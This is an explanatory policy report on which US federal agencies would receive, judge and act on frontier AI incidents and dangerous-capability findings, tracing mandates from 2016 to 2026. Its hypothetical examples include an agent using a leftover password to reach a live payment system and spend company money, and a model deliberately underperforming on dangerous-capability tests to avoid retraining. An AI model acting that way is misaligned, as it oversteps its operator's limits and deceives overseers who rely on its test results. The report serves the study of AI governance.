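# Which United States agency would respond to a frontier AI incident or dangerous capability finding

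## The federal agencies involved and what a response consists of

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A small number of companies build and test these models, and increasingly let them work as agents that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. Tests and accidents sometimes reveal something alarming, such as a model that can break into well-defended computers. No single US federal agency is responsible for receiving, judging and acting on such a warning. The Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice, Defense, Energy and the Treasury, and several White House offices, each have part of the job.

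The division of labor is clearer for cyberattacks. Under the federal doctrine set by a 2016 presidential directive, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads threat response, which means pursuing the attacker, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads asset response, which means helping the victim. This doctrine assumes there is an attacker and a victim, but a warning about an AI model may involve neither.

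Official names changed during 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". The terms do not differ technically. The administration also calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.

### Four kinds of event

A capability finding is evidence, from testing done before any harm occurs, that a model can do something dangerous. Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on a copy of the software that runs water-treatment plants, and the model writes a working attack in an afternoon. Nobody has suffered a loss or broken a law. The urgent questions are whether the company should release the model and who should repair the software first.

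A control incident occurs when AI agents, without instructions to do so, take significant actions that break limits their operator has set. Suppose an agent is asked to speed up a company's billing program inside a sealed test system. It finds a password an engineer left in a file, uses it to reach the live payment system, and spends the company's money on more computing time.

The term comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. Under their definition, an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent obeys a command that a criminal hid in a web page, it is therefore following instructions, and the event is primarily an attack. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable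 or imminent risk of one.

A misalignment warning is evidence that a model pursues aims or uses methods its developer did not intend, whether or not anyone has been harmed. For example, researchers might catch a model deliberately giving weak answers on tests of dangerous skills because it has inferred that a high score would lead its developer to retrain it. The model would not have exceeded any limit on its access, but the researchers would have reason to distrust all its other test results.

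People carry out ordinary cyberattacks. For example, a gang buys a stolen password, enters a hospital's network and encrypts the patient records for ransom. If the gang uses an AI model to write the malicious code, the event is still an ordinary cyberattack, because people gave the instructions.

Control incidents and cyberattacks are easy to confuse, and one event can be both. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its information. If the billing agent had broken into a bank, the bank would have suffered an ordinary intrusion and could have called the FBI. The agent's operator would also have had a control incident, and the bank's call would not have addressed why the agent broke in. A control incident does not have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical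 machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorization.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, treats loss of control as a failure of human oversight over an autonomous, general-purpose AI that leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A billing agent that an engineer stops after one purchase would meet the 2026 definition of a control incident but probably not RAND's.

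Federal incident-response guidance does not yet distinguish cybersecurity incidents that involve AI from AI misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency, plans to revise its core guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part on the first category and possibly another on the second.

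### The stages of a response

A government response has up to six stages: receiving the report, judging the evidence, helping any victims, investigating the cause, restricting the model if it is dangerous, and telling the public. An agency that is strong at one stage may have no authority at the next.

A response begins when an agency receives a report, and for most AI warnings that depends on the developer volunteering one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the order of reporting in the October guidance. A company should first make any reports the law requires, including cyber incident reports to CISA and law enforcement, and then volunteer information about the AI side of the incident to Commerce and the National Security Agency (NSA). The voluntary report should focus on what the AI agents did without permission and why, because a description of the compromised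 computers alone would leave that out.

The evidence is harder to judge than it is for a burglary or a virus because the developer holds nearly all of it. Under the guidance, companies should keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its logs, its reasoning traces and records of the actions that safeguards blocked. An agency that cannot obtain these has little to judge except the company's own account.

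Helping victims means restoring their systems and fixing the vulnerability, including for third parties whose computers an AI agent passed through to reach its target. After a capability finding there are no victims yet, so responders instead warn the owners of vulnerable software and get them fixes before it is attacked.

Investigators of a control incident look for its cause, which may be a badly specified task, a weak barrier or something in the model's training. The skills they need only partly overlap with those used to find the culprit in a cyberattack.

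Restricting a model can mean delaying its release, limiting who may use it, cutting off foreign users or withdrawing it. The developer can take any of these steps immediately and on its own authority. The most contested point in the cases that follow is whether any agency can require them.

Public disclosure comes last and has the weakest rules. National Law Review summarizes the October practice as sharing information publicly when and where a requirement applies, so a company with no such requirement can stay silent.

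### The agencies and their powers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and its official abbreviation has been CAISSI since autumn 2026. The commerce secretary has made it industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Participation by companies is voluntary. CAISI can ask for a model and report what it found, but the agreements give it no way to make a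 company submit a model or withhold one from release.

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has a firmer legal basis and the power to issue binding orders, though not to the parties most AI warnings would concern. Congress created it in 2018. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, CISA's statutory tasks include leading the national response on behalf of cyber victims, securing federal information systems and giving technical help to the owners of critical infrastructure. To protect federal systems, Homeland Security can issue a binding operational directive, which the U.S. Code (2020) defines as a compulsory direction to an agency. The department used this power in 2017 to make agencies remove Kaspersky's antivirus software, and CISA could presumably use it to make them stop running an AI model it thought unsafe. The U.S. Code exempts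 national security systems from these directives, and the directives do not bind private developers.

CISA mostly has to ask companies to cooperate. Under the U.S. Code, its operations center gives technical assistance "upon request". CISA's *Subpoena Process* describes a narrow power to issue subpoenas to identify and notify the owners of internet-connected systems that have specific vulnerabilities. A company that receives such a notice does not have to fix anything, according to CISA's *Responding to Notice of a Subpoena*. A 2022 law will require many infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents, and the U.S. Code gives CISA another subpoena power to enforce that requirement. The rule implementing the law was still under White House review in November 2026.

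The FBI, part of the Department of Justice, enforces the federal computer-crime laws. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 survey by an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, lists it as the lead agency for investigating cyber intrusions. Its agents can ask anyone for an interview. Through prosecutors and courts, they can also obtain grand jury subpoenas for a developer's records and warrants for its computers. Both require a suspected crime, and a dangerous test result in a company's own laboratory is not ordinarily one. The main computer-crime statute also depends on what a person did knowingly or intentionally, so it is hard to apply to an AI agent that acted without instructions.

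The NSA is the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Its director also commands US Cyber Command and serves as "National Manager" for the security of classified and military networks. A 2022 presidential memorandum lets the National Manager issue binding directives to the agencies that run those networks. Under Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, the director also decides which AI models are "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. The label does not ban a model, and its developer may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. The NSA security center (the AI Security Center until autumn 2026) also works with willing companies to protect their models from theft and copying.

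The rest of the Department of Defense is relevant mainly as a network owner and a customer. It must secure its own systems, and by statute and contract it can require defense contractors to report cyber incidents on theirs. It can also set conditions in its purchasing contracts. Cyber Command directs military operations in cyberspace, which the president can use against a foreign attacker. None of this gives the department authority over a developer that has no defense contract.

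The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design or support nuclear weapons. According to Horizon, these three have classified facilities and deep expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so they are well suited to assess a weapons-related finding. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the department control over nuclear-weapons design information, and other statutes make it the lead agency for cybersecurity in the energy sector. It has no comparable power over AI models, and Executive Order 14409 gives it no task, so its laboratories examine a model when a developer or another agency brings them one.

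The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, is part of Commerce but separate from NIST. Of the agencies discussed here, it comes closest to having the power to restrict what a developer does with its own model. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require a license before controlled technology goes abroad, and it can impose that requirement on a single company by letter. Its AI work mostly concerned chips until June 2026, when, according to Horizon, Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to one particular frontier model. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models, but the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor points out that the disclaimer does not address export controls, and considers a covered frontier model a strong candidate for them. The bureau's power does not extend to use by Americans within the United States.

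The Treasury came late to AI security, through its role as the lead federal agency for the security of the financial sector. Its cybersecurity office circulates threat information and coordinates incident responses in that sector, and the department can impose sanctions on foreign attackers. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), enlarged its role by putting it in charge of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in which AI companies and infrastructure operators are to look for software flaws, confirm them and decide which repairs go out first. The companies take part voluntarily. Under the order, Treasury also joins the NSA and CISA in building the classified tests that set the threshold for a covered frontier model. Commerce, through NIST, only has to be consulted.

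The White House offices direct agencies and persuade companies, because an executive order binds the executive branch but can bind a private firm only with a statute behind it. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created and which has a few dozen staff, reportedly led much of the drafting of Executive Order 14409. The Office of Science and Technology Policy is consulted on the model tests. The National Security Council's role is less clear. Horizon finds no role for it in the order, while the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* includes it among the bodies attached to one of the order's 30-day tasks. Formal roles are also a poor guide to influence. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach that the order took, and Horizon warns that influence among these offices shifts quickly.

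The table shows only the formal authority each body has at each of the six stages. S marks entries based on statute, P those based on a presidential order or directive, and V those based on voluntary agreement or reporting. A dash means that none of the authorities above assigns the stage to that body, though the body may still be able to act, for instance by publishing a warning.

| Body | Receive a report | Judge the evidence | Help victims | Investigate | Restrict the model | Tell the public |
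|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V | V | – | – | – | – |
| CISA | S from federal civilian agencies; V from companies | S for cyber incidents; P for model tests | S, on request | S, narrow subpoenas | S, federal civilian systems only | S, cyber threats |
| FBI | V | S, suspected crimes | – | S and P | – | – |
| NSA | V | P, designates covered models | P, classified and military networks | P, foreign intelligence | – | – |
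| Rest of Defense | S, contractors' cyber incidents | – | S, own networks | S, own networks | V, contract terms | – |
| Energy and its laboratories | – | S, nuclear-weapons information | S, energy sector | – | – | – |
| Export-control bureau | – | S, what to control | – | S, export violations | S, foreign access only | – |
| Treasury | V, software flaws | P, model tests | S, financial sector | – | – | – |
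| White House offices | – | P, consulted on model tests | P, coordination | – | – | – |

The table has many entries for judging evidence but very few for restricting a model. The two statutory entries for restriction cover federal computers and foreign users, so none of these powers lets an agency order a developer to withdraw a model from American customers. The entries for judging evidence are mostly voluntary, and the compulsory ones concern cyber incidents, so none of the compulsory ones covers a developer whose model deceives its testers without any intrusion.

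### The four questions and the meaning of "owner"

An agency with formal authority may not be the one that acts, so each case below ends by identifying who learned first, who had to be told, who could judge the evidence, and who could compel action. These can be four different bodies. For example, a developer may learn of a danger months before anyone else, have no duty to report it to any federal agency, rely on CAISI or an Energy Department laboratory for a second opinion, and be subject to compulsion only by the export-control bureau.

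An owner is a single body that must be told of a warning, can judge it and has the power to act on it. CAISI can judge a model but has no right to be told about it and no power to restrict it. The export-control bureau can restrict foreign access, but no one has to report test results to it.

CISA already has the authority to handle one kind of incident, an intrusion into a civilian federal agency. The affected agency must report to CISA, CISA's analysts can judge the evidence, and a binding directive can make every civilian agency fix the same vulnerability. Most of this does not apply when the target is a private company. As of November 2026, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, and CISA cannot order a company to repair its systems. The 2022 reporting law (CIRCIA)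 should require many companies to report once its rule takes effect, probably in early 2027 according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The law will not let CISA order repairs, and it covers only incidents that jeopardize an information system or the information on it, which excludes capability findings and most misalignment warnings.

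## How the 2025 change of mandate affected Commerce and CISA

In October 2024 President Biden gave a small office in the Commerce Department much of what it would need to take responsibility for AI warnings. Other agencies had to send the office their test results, and the office was to tell developers when a model looked dangerous. Within eight months a new commerce secretary had renamed the office and rewritten its tasks. CISA kept its legal powers through 2025 but lost many of the people and much of the money it needed to use them.

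### The AI Safety Institute's mission

The office was the AI Safety Institute, which the Department of Commerce (2023) announced in the week that Biden signed an executive order on AI. The department said the institute would "lead the U.S. government's efforts on AI safety and trust". It was to develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". The announcement named no particular dangers, such as misalignment, loss of control, hacking or biological weapons, but the mission was broad enough to cover them all. The strategic vision that the department released for the institute in May 2024 was just as general, and started from the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

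In October 2024, Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). It directed the AI Safety Institute to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release, covering "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate". The Department of Energy was responsible for nuclear risk, and the NSA for classified tests of hacking ability.

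A second list in the memorandum gives some idea of what "system autonomy" meant. The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two unreleased models. The tests were to cover whether the models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and also whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or build and deploy other dangerous models without much human help.

These instructions do not name misalignment or loss of control. The autonomy clauses come close, but they concern what a model can do. A test can show that a model is able to break into a server unaided without showing whether it would do so against its developer's wishes, which is the subject of a misalignment warning. The institute could still have studied that question, because Biden let it add "other risks identified by AISI" (the institute's abbreviation) to the list.

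Under the memorandum, if the institute or any other agency concluded that a model's capabilities could significantly harm public safety, the institute had to tell the developer and pass on any advice on reducing the risk. Agencies that tested AI systems had to share their results with the institute within 30 days. Once a year the institute had to report to the president, through the national security adviser, on what the tests had found, whether the models had needed fixes and whether the fixes had worked.

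On the four questions, this arrangement was strongest inside the government. Agencies had to tell the institute what they learned, and the institute had the people to judge it. Developers had no duty to report anything, and they could refuse to have a model tested or ignore the institute's advice. The route ran mainly from the government to the company. An engineer who found a problem first could call the institute, since it was industry's main contact, but the memorandum did not require the company to do so.

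Most of these duties were due after Biden left office. The deadline for testing two models was late April 2025, and the deadline for the first annual report was late July. By July the institute had a new name and different tasks.

### Lutnick's June 2025 statement

Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced the change on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had long used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and he promised innovators relief from such standards. The institute, now called CAISI, stayed in NIST and kept its testing voluntary. Lutnick wanted its evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

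These are the first three risks on Biden's list, in the same order. The statement omits the fourth, system autonomy, and the open-ended reference to other risks. Neither list mentions misalignment or loss of control. The word "safety" appears in the statement only in the institute's old name.

Lutnick's wording does not forbid anything, since "such as" leaves the list of risks open, but much depends on what counts as "demonstrable". If the word excludes dangers that researchers have only reasoned about, it probably excluded most loss-of-control scenarios in mid-2025. After an agent has escaped a test system and reached a stranger's computers, the risk has been demonstrated, and CAISI could study loss of control under Lutnick's existing mandate.

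Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked CAISI to look for deceptive behavior, but only in adversaries' AI systems, where it is to assess "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior." A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. If a Chinese company planted one in a model that American utilities use, assessing it would clearly be CAISI's job. The mandate has no equivalent instruction for an American model that learned to deceive its testers during training.

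Some of CAISI's new tasks had little to do with danger, such as assessing the state of international AI competition and representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Lutnick did not mention the annual report to the president or the job of passing warnings to developers.

He did not cancel them either, and could not have, because a cabinet secretary cannot rescind a president's memorandum. NSM-25 and Lutnick's statement both stood for another year, until Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called NSM-25 outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" that slowed the adoption of AI. The new memorandum is about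 the military and intelligence agencies and does not mention Commerce or CAISI. It contains no replacement for the 30-day sharing rule or for the route by which findings reached developers.

### The AI Action Plan's assignments

Seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, the administration published a general AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). It makes recommendations to federal agencies, and those relevant to a warning or an incident have no deadlines. The table lists these recommendations and the bodies that were to lead them.

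| Task | Lead | Others involved |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier models for national security risks | CAISI | Developers; agencies with cyber and weapons expertise |
| Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | CAISI | National security agencies |
| Bring AI into the standards, practices and equipment of incident response teams | NIST, including CAISI | AI and cybersecurity companies |
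| Add AI to CISA's incident and vulnerability playbooks | None named | Agencies' security chiefs, who would consult CAISI and others |
| Set up a center to share AI threat information with critical infrastructure | Homeland Security | CAISI; Office of the National Cyber Director |
| Advise companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | Homeland Security | None named |
| Encourage the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities | Defense, Homeland Security, Director of National Intelligence | Four White House offices |
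| Help developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI, intelligence agencies | Developers |
| Research interpretability, control and robustness | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency | CAISI; National Science Foundation |

The plan gave CAISI more work than Lutnick's statement had, and White House backing for that work. CISA did less well, because the tasks on threat information went to its parent department. The plan names CISA itself only in connection with the playbooks, the step-by-step procedures that federal agencies follow when someone breaks into their systems.

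For the evaluations, the White House listed cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and new security vulnerabilities. That list is wider than Lutnick's but still omits anything a model might do on its own initiative. The White House takes up that subject in a different chapter, where it concedes that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" and proposes research into interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and into systems for controlling AI. Its stated reason is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. The research is a program for the Pentagon's technology agency, with CAISI as a partner. It might well produce the methods needed to judge a misalignment warning, but it does not make anyone responsible for receiving one.

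In the plan's recommendation on incident response, the White House wanted agencies to prepare for AI system failures, so as to limit the damage to critical services, and to build AI into "existing incident response doctrine". This meant adding AI to the cyber arrangements CISA and NIST already ran. NIST would work with industry so that response teams had the right standards and "fly-away kits", the portable equipment a team takes to a victim's site. CISA's playbooks would require an agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer, CAISI and others during an incident.

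The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, welcomed the idea, arguing that advance planning prepares the government for an AI emergency. That seems right, but a consultation rule for federal security officers helps only when the failing system belongs to a federal agency. It gives a private developer no one to contact, and it does not settle which agency would lead if the failure were not a cyber incident.

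NIST publicly took up its part at a workshop on 14 May 2026, where Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident in *AI Incident Management*. Raunak works in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Cihon at CAISI. The first category covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data. The second covers misuse, such as a criminal using a model to help make a bioweapon, and malfunction, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended shortcut to a high score.

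Reward hacking is a standard example of misalignment, so CAISI's staff were considering at least part of that subject a year after Lutnick's statement. Their working definitions are broader for attacks than for malfunctions. An attack on an AI system counts as an incident if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the system or its data, but a malfunction counts only if it "caused harm". The billing agent that spends its company's money would therefore count, but the model that deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous skills would not, because it has not yet caused harm. These definitions came from discussion slides, not policy, and the October 2026 guidance later closed part of the gap by including a category for near-misses.

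Trump's June 2026 memorandum defines AI incident response more narrowly for the military and intelligence agencies. The definition covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", whether caused by a technical malfunction or an attack. A model that performs well while deceiving its operators would be hard to fit under it.

### What CAISI did with its mandate

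CAISI continued to test models. The institute had announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, traces the new terms to Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. This suggests that the narrower list of risks carried over into the agreements, though neither account describes the clauses that changed.

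Testing expanded in one respect. Lutnick had spoken of unclassified evaluations, but the 2026 agreements also support testing in classified settings, where testers can compare a model's answers with secrets that the government cannot show a company. CAISI also worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data, and started an initiative on standards for AI agents. Control incidents involve agents, so these standards may matter, but the initiative's announced purpose is to make agents secure and compatible with one another, and companies don't have to follow the standards.

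The total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 is good evidence that testing continued after the name change, but it is weak evidence about misalignment because it combines every subject that CAISI and its predecessor examined.

CAISI did this on a small budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a Transformer article that argues for a stronger CAISI, puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million. Of that, $10 million comes from Congress's annual appropriations. The rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, so about a third of the budget is temporary. The British government's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Transformer still rates the technical ability of CAISI's small staff among the best in Washington.

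CAISI has a weaker legal position than CISA. Abolishing CISA would take an act of Congress, but no law sets out CAISI's duties. A House Science Committee background paper for a hearing (2026) describes how the Biden administration established the institute in 2023 and Lutnick restructured and renamed it in 2025. Congress voted on neither step. A later secretary could quickly restore system autonomy to the list of risks or close the office. Several members of Congress want to write CAISI's role into law, but as of November 2026 its existence still depended on executive branch decisions.

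In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom Commerce had chosen to lead CAISI, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, but names no source for this. The hostility is well documented, since the company was then in court over Trump's decision to designate it a supply chain risk. Chris Fall had taken over as director by early May.

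Transformer also reports that in May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer is the only source for both reports, and it gives no official reason for the halt in publishing. A developer that receives a CAISI finding can still act on it, and so can any agency that CAISI tells. But if the halt is as complete as Transformer describes, a hospital, a power company or a foreign government that relies on the same model would learn of the danger only if the developer disclosed it. Outside researchers would also lose their only means of checking CAISI's judgments.

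### CISA's losses

CISA's mandate did not change in 2025 as CAISI's did, but the agency lost people, money and leadership. According to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, by the spring of 2026 the administration had slashed CISA's funding, staffing and resources and proposed further cuts for the next year, and the nominee for director had waited in the Senate for more than a year.

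An acting director has the same legal powers as a confirmed one but less standing, which matters a lot because CISA must rely on persuasion. Its influence over a water company, for example, depends on whether the company knows CISA's staff, trusts their advice and gets an answer when it calls.

The clearest sign that the change affected CISA's AI work came that spring, when Anthropic announced a model with unusual hacking skills. Anthropic had briefed both CISA and NIST. Axios reported that CISA would typically take a leading role in working out how such a model could help infrastructure owners defend themselves. Instead, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, led the administration's response. CISA declined to comment.

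The cuts are only one possible reason CISA kept quiet. Axios describes officials in general as reluctant to touch anything involving Anthropic during the lawsuit, so a fully staffed CISA might have kept quiet too. The White House may also have wanted control of an issue that the president's advisers were arguing about. Still, the cuts would make it harder for CISA to take the lead next time. Jake Braun, a former deputy national cyber director, told Axios that White House meetings with executives achieve little unless staff at agencies such as CISA and NIST turn them into policy and talk to the people who run the systems. Cairncross's small office cannot do that work for the whole country.

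NSM-25 had told CISA to help apply the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure and to publish warnings about AI vulnerabilities with the FBI and NSA. The Action Plan then gave Homeland Security the new threat-sharing center and the job of advising companies on AI flaws, and CISA is the part of the department with the expertise for both. CISA kept some of its AI work going, and its name is on the October 2026 guidance. But in June 2026 the president gave a related task, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, to the Treasury.

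### Whether the work on misalignment survived

Commentators have disagreed since the week of the 2025 changes about whether the institute's mission changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, called the renaming a sign of "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

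Carvao is right about the emphasis of the official texts, but on misalignment they support a smaller claim than critics tend to make. The government removed system autonomy, the item on the institute's list under which misalignment research fitted most naturally. Misalignment itself had never been listed by name. The government also dropped the freedom to add new risks and, in 2026, the memorandum that required other agencies to share their findings.

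MacKenzie wrote within days of the announcement, before there was any record to judge, so his remark is better taken as a hope. Later evidence partly supports it. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it continues to test frontier models and do research as it did under Biden. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and is among the best-known researchers in that field. His job title keeps the word "safety", which Lutnick's statement dropped. Cihon and Raunak also included reward hacking, which suggests that the staff interpret their mandate broadly.

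This evidence is weak because it concerns individuals. Christiano can leave, or the White House can remove him as quickly as it removed Burns. Since the halt to publishing, outsiders have also found it harder to tell how much of the testing covers misalignment.

Carvao's reading seems the more important of the two for responding to a warning, because expertise without an assigned duty leaves the response too much to chance. If a developer had called CAISI in July 2026 about the model that deliberately does badly on tests, somebody there would very likely have understood the problem at once and might have asked to test the model. But the instruction to share such findings with the national security adviser had disappeared with NSM-25 the month before, as had the rule that would have brought CAISI similar results from the NSA or the Energy Department's laboratories.

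## An attack run by people using an AI model

When people use an AI model to break into computers, the federal government can apply its existing rules for cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believes works for the Chinese state had used its AI model, Claude, to try to break into about 30 organizations.

### Who leads under the 2016 directive

President Obama issued PPD-41, the directive on cyber incidents, in July 2016. According to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*, his homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said it would help answer a question that companies and citizens asked too often after an attack: "who do I call for help?"

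The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" computers, the infrastructure they control or the information they hold. This can include a software flaw that nobody has exploited yet. An incident is significant if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Neither definition requires an attacker, so an AI agent that broke into a bank's network on its own could cause a cyber incident.

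The attacker matters because of how the directive divides the work. In its threat response, the FBI works out who is responsible, links related incidents and looks for ways to disrupt the attackers. In its asset response, CISA also looks for other organizations with the same weakness as the victim. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which means analyzing trends, finding gaps in what the government knows and helping to weaken the adversary's capabilities.

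Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital calls the FBI. The FBI must quickly notify the other relevant agencies, so the hospital does not have to know which one to call. CISA can then help the hospital restore its systems while the FBI investigates the gang. The hospital deals with its own patients, lawyers and reporters, and the government generally lets it decide when to tell the public. The government may still issue its own statement if a significant federal interest requires it.

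For a significant incident, the agencies can also set up a temporary Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The National Security Council's senior committees can order one, as can the Cyber Response Group, a standing body that coordinates policy. *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) made the president's cybersecurity coordinator, or an equivalent successor, chair of the Cyber Response Group. Two agencies can request a coordination group, and the government must form one if a significant incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

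A coordination group normally includes the three lead agencies and the agency responsible for the affected sector, such as the Treasury for banks. It can also include companies, state governments and foreign partners. Each agency keeps its existing powers and control of its own staff, so the group can divide the work but gains no authority to make an AI developer shut down a model.

### Whether an AI developer would have to report

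The directive covers what agencies must do once they know of an attack, but it does not require private companies to report one. Congress addressed part of that problem in 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Covered companies will have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

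These duties are not yet in force. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and then its own target of September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), it sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, where it was still under review as of 11 November. CISA published a more detailed reporting form on 9 November, but private companies do not have to use it.

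The CIRCIA reporting rule would probably cover a large AI developer. The 2024 draft would cover about 316,000 organizations across 16 sectors, including information technology, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). National Law Review expects the rule to apply generally to any company in those sectors that is too large to count as a small business. OpenAI and Anthropic have billions of dollars in revenue, so size would not exempt them. The main doubt is whether the final rule will be narrower. Industry and members of Congress objected that the draft covered too many companies, and it is unclear how CISA will respond, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*.

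Even a covered developer might have nothing to report in a case like the one Anthropic disclosed, because the law requires a company to report incidents that it experiences itself. The attackers opened accounts and used Claude against other organizations, but they did not break into Anthropic's own systems. The organizations they broke into would have the duty to report, if the American rule covered them.

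Those organizations might not know that the attackers had used an AI model. A company can see from its own logs that someone has stolen a password and copied a database, but the instructions given to the model are in the AI developer's logs. CISA could therefore receive reports from several victims and miss the connection between them, while the developer, the only company able to explain it, had no duty to report anything.

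### CISA's exercises and its playbook

CISA tried to open a voluntary channel for this kind of information before the 2025 cuts. In 2024 it held two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to an invented emergency. Microsoft hosted one in June, with more than 50 experts from government and industry, and the AI company Scale AI hosted another in September. The participants came through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with technology and security companies, and included federal and foreign officials. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to find out what information participants would need beyond what they share in a conventional cyber incident.

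CISA used the lessons in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook asks companies to share information about attacks on AI systems and vulnerabilities in them. A useful report would cover how the company discovered the problem, which models, software or data it affected, the attacker's methods, and the company's response. Other companies can use technical traces, such as the attacker's internet addresses, to check whether the same attacker has connected to their systems. CISA can pass on warnings and coordinate a response with other agencies.

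Sharing is voluntary, and the playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to shield companies from some of the liability that sharing could create. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* reports that this law expired on 1 October 2025 and that Congress revived it on 12 November, but only through 30 January 2026. A company that discovered an attack in mid-October 2025 would have had to decide what to tell CISA without that protection.

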